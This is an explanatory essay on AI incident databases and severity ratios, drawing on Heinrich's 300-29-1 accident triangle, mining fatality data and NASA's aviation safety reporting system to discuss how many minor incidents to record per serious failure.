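# How many minor AI incidents to collect for each serious failure

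## Incidents, near misses and the ratio between them

An AI incident database collects records of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Aviation and other safety-critical industries have long kept similar databases, and people who work on AI have begun to copy them. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes the public AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,000 reports. According to the paper, the database was built because companies keep making the same mistakes when they have no shared record of past failures.

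Any organisation that keeps an AI incident database has to decide how minor a failure can be and still be recorded. It would certainly record a death, but for each death there may be hundreds or thousands of small failures. If an analyst needs half an hour to check and file one report, recording 300 small failures for every serious one takes 150 hours per serious failure, or about a month of one person's work. Recording 1,000 takes 500 hours, or about three months.

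The decision would be much easier if we knew the ratio of minor to serious AI failures. Safety engineers have a famous ratio for workplace accidents, which the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* still teaches. Herbert Heinrich's 1931 figures give 300 accidents without injury and 29 minor injuries for each major injury. To find out whether a similar ratio holds for AI, we first need to know what to count, and the people who collect AI failures don't agree on that.

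### What counts as an incident

Most of the disagreement is about events that did no harm. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "AI incident" for events in which an AI system led to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classifies events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, as "AI hazards". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both harm events and near misses. So does the AI Incident Database, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, which compares the definitions in use. A ratio between minor and serious events needs the broader definition, because many of the minor events it counts harmed nobody.

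The definitions below take the wide sense. The examples all concern an imaginary pharmacy chain with a chatbot on its website.

- An *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or could plausibly have done so. The chatbot tells a customer that two medicines are safe together when they are not.
- A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The chatbot tells a customer to take twice the right dose, and the pharmacist at the counter puts her right.
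- A *minor incident* is a near miss, or an incident whose actual harm was slight. The chatbot gives the wrong closing time and a customer makes a wasted trip.
- A *serious failure* is an incident that caused death, grave injury, major disruption or comparable harm, though laws set narrower or wider limits. A customer takes the double dose and ends up in intensive care.
- *Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could occur. For dosing errors, it is the number of conversations in which customers ask about doses.
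- The *capture rate* is the share of events of a given severity that reach a database. If the chatbot gives out 500 wrong closing times and five of them reach the company's log, the capture rate is 1%.

The *severity ratio* is then the number of minor incidents that occur for each serious failure.

The boundaries of these terms are imprecise. *AI Incident Collection*, a short guide by Frase and Dixon from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner stuck on the stairs as an event too minor to require reporting. Above that level, severity has several dimensions. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* includes among them the number of people affected, whether the harm is reversible, and whether it can be quantified. A slight harm to a million people could count as either minor or serious.

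Raw incident counts mislead without a measure of exposure, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines as "the opportunity for harm to occur". In one case, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it. The number that went wrong rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to about 4 million in 2025. But the total number of these conversations roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from about 60% to about a third. The figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's published data on ChatGPT to every chatbot. Still, someone who saw only the count would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous to talk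 to, when on this estimate each conversation had become safer.

### Three claims behind one ratio

People who quote a severity ratio may be making any of three claims. The first is that the ratio is stable, so a count of minor incidents gives a rough estimate of how many serious failures to expect. The second is that minor and serious events share causes, which safety researchers call the common-cause hypothesis. The third and boldest is that acting on minor events prevents serious ones. The third claim does not follow from the first, though it is easy to assume it does. A ratio can be stable even when minor and serious events have different causes and acting on the minor ones fails to prevent the serious ones.

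In a typical month, the pharmacy chain's chatbot has 200,000 conversations about opening hours and gets the closing time wrong in 0.5% of them, causing 1,000 wasted trips. It also has 50,000 conversations about doses, and on average one of these puts somebody in hospital. The severity ratio is 1,000 to 1. If both kinds of conversation double, the chain can expect 2,000 wasted trips and two hospital cases, so the ratio stays the same. But the wrong closing times come from an out-of-date timetable, while the dangerous doses come from the chatbot confusing pounds with kilograms when a parent types in a child's weight. Updating the timetable stops the wasted trips but children still get the wrong dose as often as before, so the ratio is stable only until somebody acts on the minor events.

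The ratio was also stable only while customers asked the same mix of questions. If questions about doses double and questions about opening hours don't, the ratio drops to 500 to 1 even though the chatbot hasn't changed. This matters more for a general-purpose system than for a factory machine, because users can start using it for a new task overnight.

Even when minor and serious errors share a cause, fixing the minor ones may not prevent the serious ones. Suppose the chatbot gets both closing times and doses wrong because it makes up an answer when it can't find one in the company's documents. Customers complain about the closing times, so staff paste the right hours into the chatbot's instructions, and the complaints stop. The chatbot still makes things up, and sooner or later it makes up a dose. The common-cause hypothesis is true here, and the minor incidents did contain a warning, but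 the repair didn't fix the underlying defect. Wei and Heim, citing work from 1999 by Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke, write that reducing near misses can also reduce harm events. That seems right where the repair reaches a cause that the two share, which one has to check case by case.

A ratio that varies from year to year also does not show that minor and serious events have different causes. The same invented dose may do nothing to a man asking about vitamin C and may kill a man on a blood thinner, so the ratio will change with the health of the people who ask. Testing whether minor and serious events share causes requires comparing the causes as well as counting the outcomes.

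When a serious incident is made up of minor ones, preventing the minor ones prevents it almost by definition. Perset and Aranda note that smaller AI incidents can accumulate into a serious one, and they worded the OECD definition to allow for this. For example, a hiring program might wrongly turn away a few applicants from one ethnic group each week. Each rejection may look slight, but together they may amount to a grave violation of rights. A severity ratio makes little sense in such a case, because it would count the same harm as both minor and serious.

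### From what happens to what the database holds

So far the ratio has been one between events in the world. Nobody sees those directly. What an organisation sees is its own records, and grave events have a far better chance of getting into them than slight ones. A death brings in families, police, lawyers and journalists, whereas a wrong closing time brings in, at most, an annoyed customer. The recorded ratio is the severity ratio after these unequal capture rates have distorted it:

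recorded ratio = severity ratio × (capture rate of minor events ÷ capture rate of serious events)

Suppose 100,000 minor events and 100 serious ones occur, a severity ratio of 1,000 to 1. If the database captures 1% of the minor events and 50% of the serious ones, it will contain 1,000 minor records and 50 serious ones, a recorded ratio of 20 to 1. Anyone who took the records at face value would underestimate the number of minor incidents per serious failure by a factor of 50.

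Getting back from the recorded ratio to the real one requires both capture rates, or at least the proportion between them. Without that, very different worlds leave the same records, and one world can leave very different records:

| Severity ratio | Minor events captured | Serious events captured | Recorded ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 1% | 50% | 20 to 1 |
| 100 to 1 | 10% | 50% | 20 to 1 |
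| 20 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 20 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 5% | 50% | 100 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1% | 100% | 10 to 1 |

In the last two rows, the recorded ratio changes because more events are reported, not because the AI behaves differently. A company that adds a "report a problem" button to its chatbot might raise its capture of minor events from 1% to 5%, which would raise its recorded ratio from 20 to 100. A regulator that gets every serious failure reported would halve the ratio.

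Wei and Heim cite two hospital figures that differ widely. In a 2016 study by Mansouri and colleagues, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and less than 1% did major harm. That makes about four and a half harmless incidents for each harmful one. The other estimate, from 2001, is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events, which at its upper end is more than sixty times the first ratio. Hospitals may differ that much, but the first figure covers only reported incidents. If staff rarely report errors that a colleague caught in time, the ratio will be low however many such errors there are. Wei and Heim apply the healthcare proportions to AI only conditionally.

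Capture rates are hard to establish because somebody has to estimate how many events went unreported, but this can be done for some kinds of event. Wei and Heim cite a 2015 estimate by Dolbeer that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one central system, and at least ten others contributed.

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were 4 million bad chatbot conversations about self-harm in 2025, but found only twelve matching entries in the AI Incident Database, six of which concerned individual people. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, those six represent fewer than two in every 100,000 such conversations. They also searched the OECD's monitor, which gathers news reports. After removing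 duplicates and composite stories, they were left with three individual cases for 2025, all involving suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm. They observe that a bad chatbot response is unlikely to enter an incident database unless somebody is physically harmed. When so few minor events are recorded, the recorded ratio of minor to serious events can fall below one, and it gives almost no indication of how often minor events occur.

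Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives the same wrong closing time to 400 people, the choice changes the ratio 400-fold. The twelve entries just mentioned are an extreme case of the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues put the number of harms in them between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all from two entries. One of those two reported an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

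### What the records are for

How many minor incidents an organisation should collect depends on how it plans to use them. Four uses are common, and each may require a different number of records.

The most obvious use of incident data is to estimate how often a given failure happens per thousand conversations or per million miles. Insurers want these rates to price their policies. Estimating them doesn't require recording every event, but it does require a known exposure and a capture rate that somebody has at least tried to measure. A modest sample that meets those conditions is more useful than a large number of complaints that don't. The sample size needed depends mainly on how rare the failure is.

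One record may be enough to reveal a new kind of failure. For this purpose, the 400th report of a wrong closing time adds nothing to the first. It helps to collect reports from many sorts of people about many sorts of use, and to group duplicates so that unusual reports aren't overlooked among familiar ones.

An organisation that also hopes to anticipate serious failures needs *precursors*, events that complete part of a known path to a serious failure. The double dose that the pharmacist caught is a precursor, because the pharmacist was the last safeguard against an injury. The wrong closing time isn't one, and collecting more errors like it would not help. A few precursors with full detail about what went wrong, and what stopped it from going further, are likely to be more useful than a long list. Forecasting from incident records is established practice in aviation and epidemiology, according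 to Sidhu and colleagues, while the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

Checking whether a fix worked requires records collected in the same way before and after the repair. Mengesha and colleagues point out that stable biases cancel when one compares two periods using the same method of measurement, so a low capture rate distorts this comparison less than it distorts an estimate of the incident rate itself. A capture rate that changes between the two periods can ruin the comparison. If the pharmacy chain corrects the dosing error and adds its "report a problem" button in the same week, reports may go up while errors go down.

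Collecting every incident would take staff time away from studying the serious ones, because the same people would have to read all the reports. Wei and Heim warn against setting reporting thresholds so low that reports of doubtful use swamp the system. Frase and Dixon want to record both small, frequent problems and rare, severe ones, but with different triggers, deadlines and levels of detail for each. They also advise setting goals and securing money and staff before collection begins. If the money or staff fall short, they suggest changing the goals to ones that need fewer resources.

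## Workplace injury records and the 300-29-1 ratio

Herbert Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company, thought insurers' statistics were the wrong kind for preventing accidents. He argued in *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention* (1929) that the form of a statistic should depend on its purpose. He divided each case into a cause, an accident and an injury. For example, a worker does something unsafe (the cause), collides with a fixed object (the accident) and breaks an arm (the injury). The severity of the injury matters to the underwriter, but Heinrich thought it was of little use for preventing the next collision.

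If luck largely decides how badly people get hurt, harmless accidents can reveal the causes of serious ones. The Open University course illustrates this with a trip hazard that nobody removes. Many people stumble over it without harm, a few get bruises or a sprain, and eventually one person breaks a limb. Removing the hazard after the first few stumbles would have prevented the fracture.

In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich estimated the 300-29-1 ratio for a group of 330 accidents. He concluded that the minor injuries hold the most valuable clues to the causes of accidents. He also held that no-injury accidents and major injuries have the same main causes in the average case, which is the common-cause hypothesis. According to *Reviewing Heinrich*, by the safety consultant Fred Manuele (2011), many teachers and safety managers went further and came to believe that reducing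 the number of accidents would reduce severe injuries to the same degree.

### What Heinrich counted

Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's files are lost. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of the book after Heinrich's death, told Manuele that he and his co-author had only the earlier editions to work from.

Later writers disagree on how many cases Heinrich studied. The trade magazine Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* gives 75,000, of which 12,000 came from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers. But Manuele connects those 75,000 cases with a different claim by Heinrich, that unsafe acts by workers cause 88% of accidents. The first three editions of Heinrich's book mention only "a most interesting and absorbing study" as the source of the 300-29-1 ratio. The fourth, published in 1959, gives a figure of over 5,000 cases. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining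 Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, put the number at about 50,000.

The largest figure, 550,000 accidents, appears in *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises*, a paper on explosions in Chinese foundries. The paper reports that 1,666 of these caused death or major injury and 48,334 caused minor injury. Dividing 550,000 by 330 gives 1,666.7, so somebody may well have calculated the counts from a round total and the ratio. It also treats the ratio as fixed, finding one sand-casting explosion in China since 2001 and inferring that there were 29 hidden minor-injury accidents and 300 hidden no-injury accidents.

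The 300 is the weakest of the three numbers, and Heinrich seems to have had very little data for it. If his 5,000 cases followed his ratio, more than 4,500 of them were accidents in which nobody got hurt, and Manuele doubts that anyone in the 1920s kept files on such events without a special study. Heinrich called the ratio an estimate and admitted that there were few data on minor injuries, "to say nothing of no-injury accidents".

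It is also unclear what the 330 accidents had in common. In a chart in the 1931 edition, Heinrich wrote that all of them "have the same cause". He dropped that sentence from the second edition and called the accidents "similar" and "of the same kind". In the third edition, he described them as of the same kind "and involving the same person". He gave no reason for the changes and mentioned no new data. He therefore added the restriction to one kind of accident and one person after he had published the ratio.

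Manuele finds the final version absurd for some accidents. On Heinrich's figures, a construction worker who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor would have ten chances in eleven of escaping unhurt. But restricting the ratio to one kind of accident is more sensible than that example suggests, because it rules out the most careless use of the triangle, which is to argue that fewer twisted ankles will mean fewer explosions. It also means we should expect a different ratio for each kind of accident, since falling from a roof is more dangerous than tripping on a carpet.

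The term "major injury" has also caused confusion. Heinrich used it for any case reported to an insurer or the state compensation commissioner, and a minor injury was a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid. He noted that most of his major injuries were not fatalities, fractures or dismemberments. Manuele describes a safety director whose company had one death and 30 injuries with days off work in a year, and who thought this confirmed the triangle. By Heinrich's definition, all 31 were major injuries.

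### Other ratios from other records

Frank Bird produced the best-known revision of the ratio in 1966, using 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies. For each serious injury, he found 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses. In a later version, given in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, a paper on understanding risk, the 600 are unsafe acts and the 30 are near misses. Depending on the version, the ratio attributed to Bird therefore gives either 600 or 30 near misses for each serious injury.

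Official statistics offer more ratios. Gordon and Risley estimated the British figures for 1995/96 in a 1999 report for the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace regulator. The Health and Safety Commission had earlier reported 249 deaths, 16,526 non-fatal injuries (presumably the more serious ones) and 138,267 injuries that kept people off work for at least three days in 1992/93. The Nomad Today, citing official statistics, reports 138,146 accidents and 30 deaths in Finland in 2017. *Developing a Multi-variate Logistic Regression Model to Analyze Accident Scenarios* gives more than 5,000 deaths and about 2.8 million injured workers for the United States in the same year. The figures from a 1991 study of confined spaces such as tanks come from Neil McManus's *Safety and Health in Confined Spaces* (1998). The row for American mines comes from Yorio and Moore's counts.

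| Records | Top category, counted as one | Lesser events for each |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | Injury that went to an insurer or the state | 29 first-aid injuries; 300 accidents without injury |
| Bird, 1966 | Serious injury | 10 first-aid injuries; 30 accidents with damage; 600 near misses |
| Confined spaces, 1991 | Serious injury or death | 1.2 minor injuries |
| Britain, 1992/93 | Death | 66 non-fatal injuries; 555 with at least three days off work |
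| Britain, 1995/96 | Death | 207 major injuries; 1,402 with over three days off work; 2,754 minor injuries |
| US mines, 2000–2012 | Year in which a mine had a death | 2.4 permanently disabling injuries; 149 with lost or restricted days; 71 other injuries; 33 events without injury |
| United States, 2017 | Death | At most 560 injuries |
| Finland, 2017 | Death | About 4,600 accidents |

The Finnish and American ratios in the table aren't directly comparable. Finland's number of accidents per death is eight times as high, but its total includes accidents on the way to work and minor cases in which the insurer paid only for medical treatment. The two British rows are three years apart, and the later one has about three times as many major injuries per death. British workplaces can't have changed that much in three years, so the two publications probably counted injuries differently.

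The choice of top category matters at least as much. Heinrich's "1" includes injuries that Gordon and Risley would have put in their second or third category. If we count the British deaths, major injuries and over-three-day injuries together as "major", there are 1,610 major injuries and 2,754 minor ones, or about 1.7 minor injuries for each major one, compared with Heinrich's 29.

The mining records show the same effect within a single set of data. With only fatal years in the top category, there are about 256 lesser events for each. That number falls to 74 when permanently disabling injuries are added to the top category, and to 0.7 when injuries with lost or restricted days are added as well. The mines are equally dangerous under all three definitions, and an analyst could defend any of them.

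Some of the variation is real. A fall in an office usually causes a bruise, but running out of air in a tank may well kill someone, so we would expect the very low ratio for confined spaces. In the mining row, the base of the triangle is narrower than its middle because the US mine regulator doesn't require reports of minor events without injury, such as stumbles, but only of certain ones, such as roof falls, explosions and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes.

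### Whether minor incidents forecast deaths

Finding out whether a workplace with many minor incidents is more likely to have a death requires following individual workplaces over time. Comparing ratios across countries can't settle it. Yorio and Moore used the regulator's records for 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to check whether the incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. The records included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

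Yorio and Moore report odds ratios, which give the factor by which the odds of a death rise for each additional incident in the previous year. An odds ratio of 1 means the incident has no predictive value. They first looked at each type of incident alone, then at all four types together with the number of hours worked.

| One more of these in the previous year | Alone | Allowing for hours worked and the other types |
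|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The drop from the first column to the second is largely an effect of size. A mine with a thousand workers has more sprains and more deaths than a mine with ten, even if it is equally safe for each worker. Once Yorio and Moore allowed for hours worked and the other types of incident, the most common type, injuries with lost or restricted days (99,643 cases), no longer predicted deaths. These injuries tend to occur at the same mines as the other reportable injuries, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Even so, a safety manager who already knew a mine's size and its other incidents would have gained little from these records when forecasting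 deaths.

Events without injury did keep some predictive value, probably because they were dangerous. About three-quarters of them were unplanned falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face. Mines that had a death the following year had nearly seven times the rate of events without injury at other mines (1.21 per 200,000 hours worked, compared with 0.18). Their rate of injuries with lost or restricted days was only about twice as high.

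Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses equal the effect of one permanently disabling injury. This appears to be a mistake, because they seem to have divided 6.63 by 0.08. Odds ratios multiply, so 25 near misses at 1.08 each are enough to raise the odds more than sixfold. With the figures that allow for mine size, it takes about 16. These numbers compare the effects of events rather than how often they occur, so they could not replace Heinrich's 300.

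The shape of the triangle depended on how Yorio and Moore defined severity. Under the regulator's categories, injuries without lost working days predicted deaths slightly better than injuries with them, the opposite of what Heinrich's triangle implies. When they grouped mines by total lost and restricted days, the expected order appeared. After adjusting for hours worked, mines with 16 days or fewer were no more likely to have a death than mines with none, while the odds were 1.75 times as high at 17 to 100 days and 2.69 times as high above 100. However, they chose these bands after trying several groupings and looking for clear differences, which may partly explain why the pattern is so neat. *The safety triangle*, a summary in ISHN from the federal institute where they worked, also says that the triangle exists for only some definitions of severity.

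The study therefore gives some support to the claim that minor incidents forecast serious ones, but not to a fixed ratio. Yorio and Moore say they have no firm evidence for one. They did not compare causes. They expect that a mine which reduces its minor incidents will reduce its risk of a death by some unknown amount, but their data do not show this, since bad management could cause both the minor incidents and the deaths. In *Heinrich Revisited*, a later paper on the same kind of data, Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) are more positive about using the triangle at a single mine, though with what they call significant caveats.

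Other evidence suggests that the ratio changes over time. In American insurance data that Manuele collected, claims became 54.7% less frequent between 1991 and 2008. Small claims fell most, and between 1999 and 2003 claims over $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims under $2,000. So serious injuries declined more slowly than minor ones, and using the 1999 ratio to predict serious injuries from minor ones in 2003 would have given too low a number. Small claims may also have fallen partly because workers and employers didn't bother to file them, which insurance records alone can't rule out.

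Anderson and Denkl found something similar in oil and gas, in a 2010 conference paper that asks whether the triangle is too simplistic. Heinrich's values held only for a large set of data covering a broad range of activities. That counts against using the ratio at a single site, where a safety manager would want it. In the five to eight years before the paper, minor accidents in the industry had fallen significantly, but deaths had stopped falling. Anderson and Denkl blamed the lack of progress on deaths on the industry's attention to minor accidents. The two trends fit that explanation, but they would look the same if deaths had become harder to prevent once companies had dealt with the easier hazards.

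### Whether the causes are the same

Testing the common-cause hypothesis requires comparing the causes of minor accidents with the causes of deaths. Salminen and colleagues did this for Finnish industrial accidents in 1992 and reported that the causes differed significantly. Yorio and Moore also cite Saloniemi and Oksanen's 1998 study of Finnish construction as evidence that accidents of different severity have distinct causes.

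RT, the Finnish construction industry's trade association, has published conflicting statements about whether minor accidents predict serious ones. On one page, RT says that the accident rate can be used to predict the probability of the most serious accidents, since hundreds of minor ones occur for each of them. But in RT's *In a coffee table discussion, Janne Sysi-Aho explains why statistics lie and tell the truth* (2024), a participant stresses that fatal accidents have different factors behind them than minor ones. The statements can be reconciled, because the predictive value of minor accidents depends on whether one pools different hazards.

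Suppose a warehouse company records 950 trips on level floors, one of them fatal, and 50 falls from ladders, five of them fatal. Trips make up 95% of the accidents, but ladders account for five of the six deaths. Across the company, the causes of minor and fatal accidents therefore differ sharply. Yet a worn rung may have caused both a fatal ladder fall and several of the 45 that weren't fatal. Halving trips would cut accidents by almost half but expected deaths by only about 8%, while halving ladder falls would cut accidents by only 2.5% but expected deaths by more than 40%.

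Linda Bellamy's work on Dutch accidents supports this reading. In a 2015 paper, she compared fatal with non-fatal occupational accidents, and occupational accidents with major industrial ones such as chemical releases. She concluded that smaller accidents can help to prevent bigger ones if both involve the same type of hazard. Her evidence came from a database that records each accident as a sequence of events, including the safety barriers that failed, so researchers can compare causes directly. By 2018, it held more than 30,000 occupational accidents and 330 releases of hazardous substances (Bellamy, 2018). The authorities had investigated all of these as reportable accidents, so the database is much more useful for studying the causes of injuries than for studying Heinrich's 300 harmless accidents, few of which anyone would have reported.

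None of this tests the boldest claim, that acting on minor events prevents serious ones. A direct test would compare workplaces that ran a programme to act on minor events with similar workplaces that did not. It would need a very large number of workplaces because deaths are rare. Yorio and Moore's data cover 27,446 mines over thirteen years, but include only 668 mine-years with a death, and most mines had none.

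### Sorting accidents by what they could have done

Andrew Hale, a safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, accepts that minor and major accidents sometimes share causes. Dunlop's *Beyond the safety triangle* summarises his argument. An object that falls from a crane may kill the person underneath, graze them or miss, and the cause is the same in each case. But at chemical plants, most of the injuries that cause lost working time come from walking around the site or from transport collisions. A fall on the stairs could never have become a large release of flammable gas, so, as Hale points out, persuading people to hold the handrail will not do much to prevent a chemical disaster.

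A good injury record may give managers false comfort about the risk of serious accidents. Hale's examples include the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. James Howe, a former safety official at the United Auto Workers, told Safety+Health that companies with award-winning injury rates had suffered some of the worst catastrophes of the previous decade. In the late 1980s, Michael Taubitz, then global safety director at General Motors, and his colleagues noticed that the hazards that killed people were unrelated to the sprains and strains in the injury statistics. Senior managers resisted this point because they believed in the 300-29-1 triangle.

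Manuele makes a similar argument, based on more than 1,700 incident investigation reports he has read. He writes that many serious injuries are singular events with several interacting causes, and that the records rarely contain a similar case. He describes a plant that produced a toxic gas with no smell or colour. The gas alarm had been deteriorating for years. Managers rejected an auditor's advice to replace it and cut the maintenance staff by a third, while supervisors let people enter the area without testing the air. Eventually someone entered the area and died. The death had many precursors, including every alarm fault and skipped test, but a log of cuts and bruises would have contained none of them.

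Heinrich's defenders reply that his critics take him too literally. The safety trainer Bob LoMastro told Safety+Health that Heinrich's "big picture" was right, because most big accidents give people earlier opportunities to correct the hazard, and that the numbers were never meant as statistical data. In *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Busch (2019) found that a group of modern safety writers attribute claims to Heinrich that his work doesn't support. Dunlop's article says Heinrich conceded, 50 years after he produced the triangle, that severe and minor injuries have different causes. Heinrich died in 1962, so the concession probably came from his co-authors on the fifth edition, which appeared in 1980.

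The defence is reasonable, but if 300-29-1 only expresses the idea that large accidents usually have warnings, nobody can use it to work out how many warnings to collect. Hale also believes that there are always signs before a major disaster, but he thinks they are more often near misses than minor injuries, and that organisations should distinguish the sequences of events that can end in disaster from those that can't.

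Many safety managers now try to sort incidents by their potential for serious injury or death. Wolters Kluwer, which sells safety software, describes a method from the Campbell Institute, part of the US National Safety Council. An event has serious potential if it could have killed or gravely injured someone had one factor been different, such as the time of day, the weather, where a person was standing or whether a safety control worked. A hammer that lands where a worker stood a minute earlier qualifies, but a paper cut does not. In its white paper, the Institute draws the high-potential events as a slice of the triangle running from top to bottom, and argues that they have different root causes from the rest.

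The test is easy to explain, but applying it takes a lot of judgement. If somebody stumbles at the top of a staircase, one assessor may say that changing a single factor would have led to a broken neck, while another may call that far-fetched. Assessors can instead ask how much energy the process could release if something went wrong. Manuele accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones well when a powerful source of energy is involved, such as heavy mobile equipment or live electrical parts. Dunlop considers the energy test a useful start, but notes that it doesn't help at sites where many possible accidents rank as high.

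Sorting can also affect what people report. Dunlop warns that workers who have to report every minor deviation, and see no value in it, will stop using the system or use it only under duress. Hale expects workers to be more willing to report a near miss that could easily have caused a major injury. If he is right, a larger share of the most useful near misses gets reported than of the rest, even before anyone sorts them.

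The share of incidents with serious potential depends heavily on which incidents people record. Yorio and Moore judged that 16,445 (74%) of the 22,140 events without injury at American mines, the falls of roof and rock, could easily have killed someone. The share is high because the regulator's list leaves out most harmless events. A mine that also recorded every stumble and dropped spanner would find a much lower share but have just as many roof falls to investigate.

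## Reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and hospitals

Heinrich had hardly any records of accidents in which nobody got hurt. Aviation authorities, nuclear regulators and hospitals now receive more such records than their staff can study in depth, so each has had to decide which reports to examine more closely.

### How NASA handles a report

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake at the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of that crash, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*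 (2026) recounts. A single report of the October near miss could have prevented the crash if it had reached the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA has run it since 1976. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots might hesitate to report their mistakes to it directly. Air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators can also submit reports.

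NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the limited immunity given to people who report. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot meets certain conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years, and the pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of the violation.

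The system excludes accidents, so its many records are almost all of near misses and can't be used to calculate the ratio of minor incidents to serious failures.

Two analysts read each report within five working days of its arrival. They classify it, decide how much further work it needs and combine it with any other reports of the same event. If they choose it for full analysis, they may phone the reporter to clear up details. They then code the report under standard headings, such as the phase of flight and the factors that contributed. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, removes other identifying details and destroys the original. NASA says that no reporter's identity has ever leaked. Removing the name protects the reporter but leaves researchers little chance of checking what the reporter said.

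When a report reveals a fixable hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever has the authority to fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, an FAA office arranged to correct a chart that showed a different direction for a holding pattern than the controllers' chart did. By April 2026, NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports.

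NASA assigns basic categories to every report but fully codes only a minority. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, put the share at an estimated 13% of the 219,092 reports received between 2008 and 2011. Analysts always coded five types of event: near collisions in the air, loss of control, critical equipment problems, severe conflicts on the ground, and flying towards terrain with the aircraft under control. They used their judgement to choose which other reports to code. InvestigateWest, in an undated article, put the share at 20% and reported that about ten part-time experts read the reports. Linda Connell, who then directed the reporting system, told both publications that its funding was flat.

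Intake has since grown from an average of about 55,000 reports a year in 2008–2011 to 106,087 in 2023. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, prepared in 2025 to renew the agency's permission to collect the reports, gives an upper estimate equivalent to 126,000 a year. If analysts still code as many reports as they did in 2011, the share they code would now be closer to 6% than 13%.

According to the same document, processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 for each of the 126,000. That would pay for about 24 minutes of an airline pilot's time at the $60 an hour NASA assumes elsewhere in the document. NASA can accept every report at this cost only because it reads most of them quickly and assigns them a category.

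### Why the number of reports is not a rate

NASA warns researchers not to infer from its database how common a problem is. The notes to its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a set of 50 reports about drones, give the example of aircraft that stray from their assigned altitude. NASA receives several thousand reports of this each year, which may cover over half of all such events or only a small fraction. Near collisions may also seem to cluster in one region only because pilots there know about the reporting system and are more willing to use it. The FAA likewise advises against using the reports to establish trends or distributions, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards and precursors.

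According to NASA, the number of reports gives a minimum for the number of events. That minimum holds only if the reporters are right about what they saw, and NASA doesn't verify their accounts. One pilot in the set of drone reports described a near collision with what might have been a drone or a kite.

The promise of immunity also affects what people report. About 20 of the 50 drone reports came from pilots who had broken rules about where or how they could fly. One pilot, whose search and rescue team had demonstrated its drones at a conference, reread the team's authorisation when he got home and found that it covered only their own county. A pilot like him has a good reason to file a report within ten days. Someone who notices a hazard without breaking a rule has less to gain from reporting it, so the records probably contain too many violations relative to other hazards.

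A rise in reports may therefore mean that people have become better at reporting. Until late 2009, American air traffic controllers who wanted to report a mistake to an independent body had to write to NASA, which received at most 1,689 reports from them in any year from 2001 to 2009. The FAA then introduced a reporting programme for controllers, with its own protections, and forwarded copies of the reports to NASA. In 2010, NASA received 8,474 reports through this programme alone. Controllers reported more because they had a new way to do so, and Connell's staff found that the reports had also become more candid and detailed.

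Something similar could happen whenever another airline starts to share its data. About 85% of the reports in NASA's 2025 estimate come from airlines that forward what their employees write, so one large airline could noticeably change the national total by joining or leaving.

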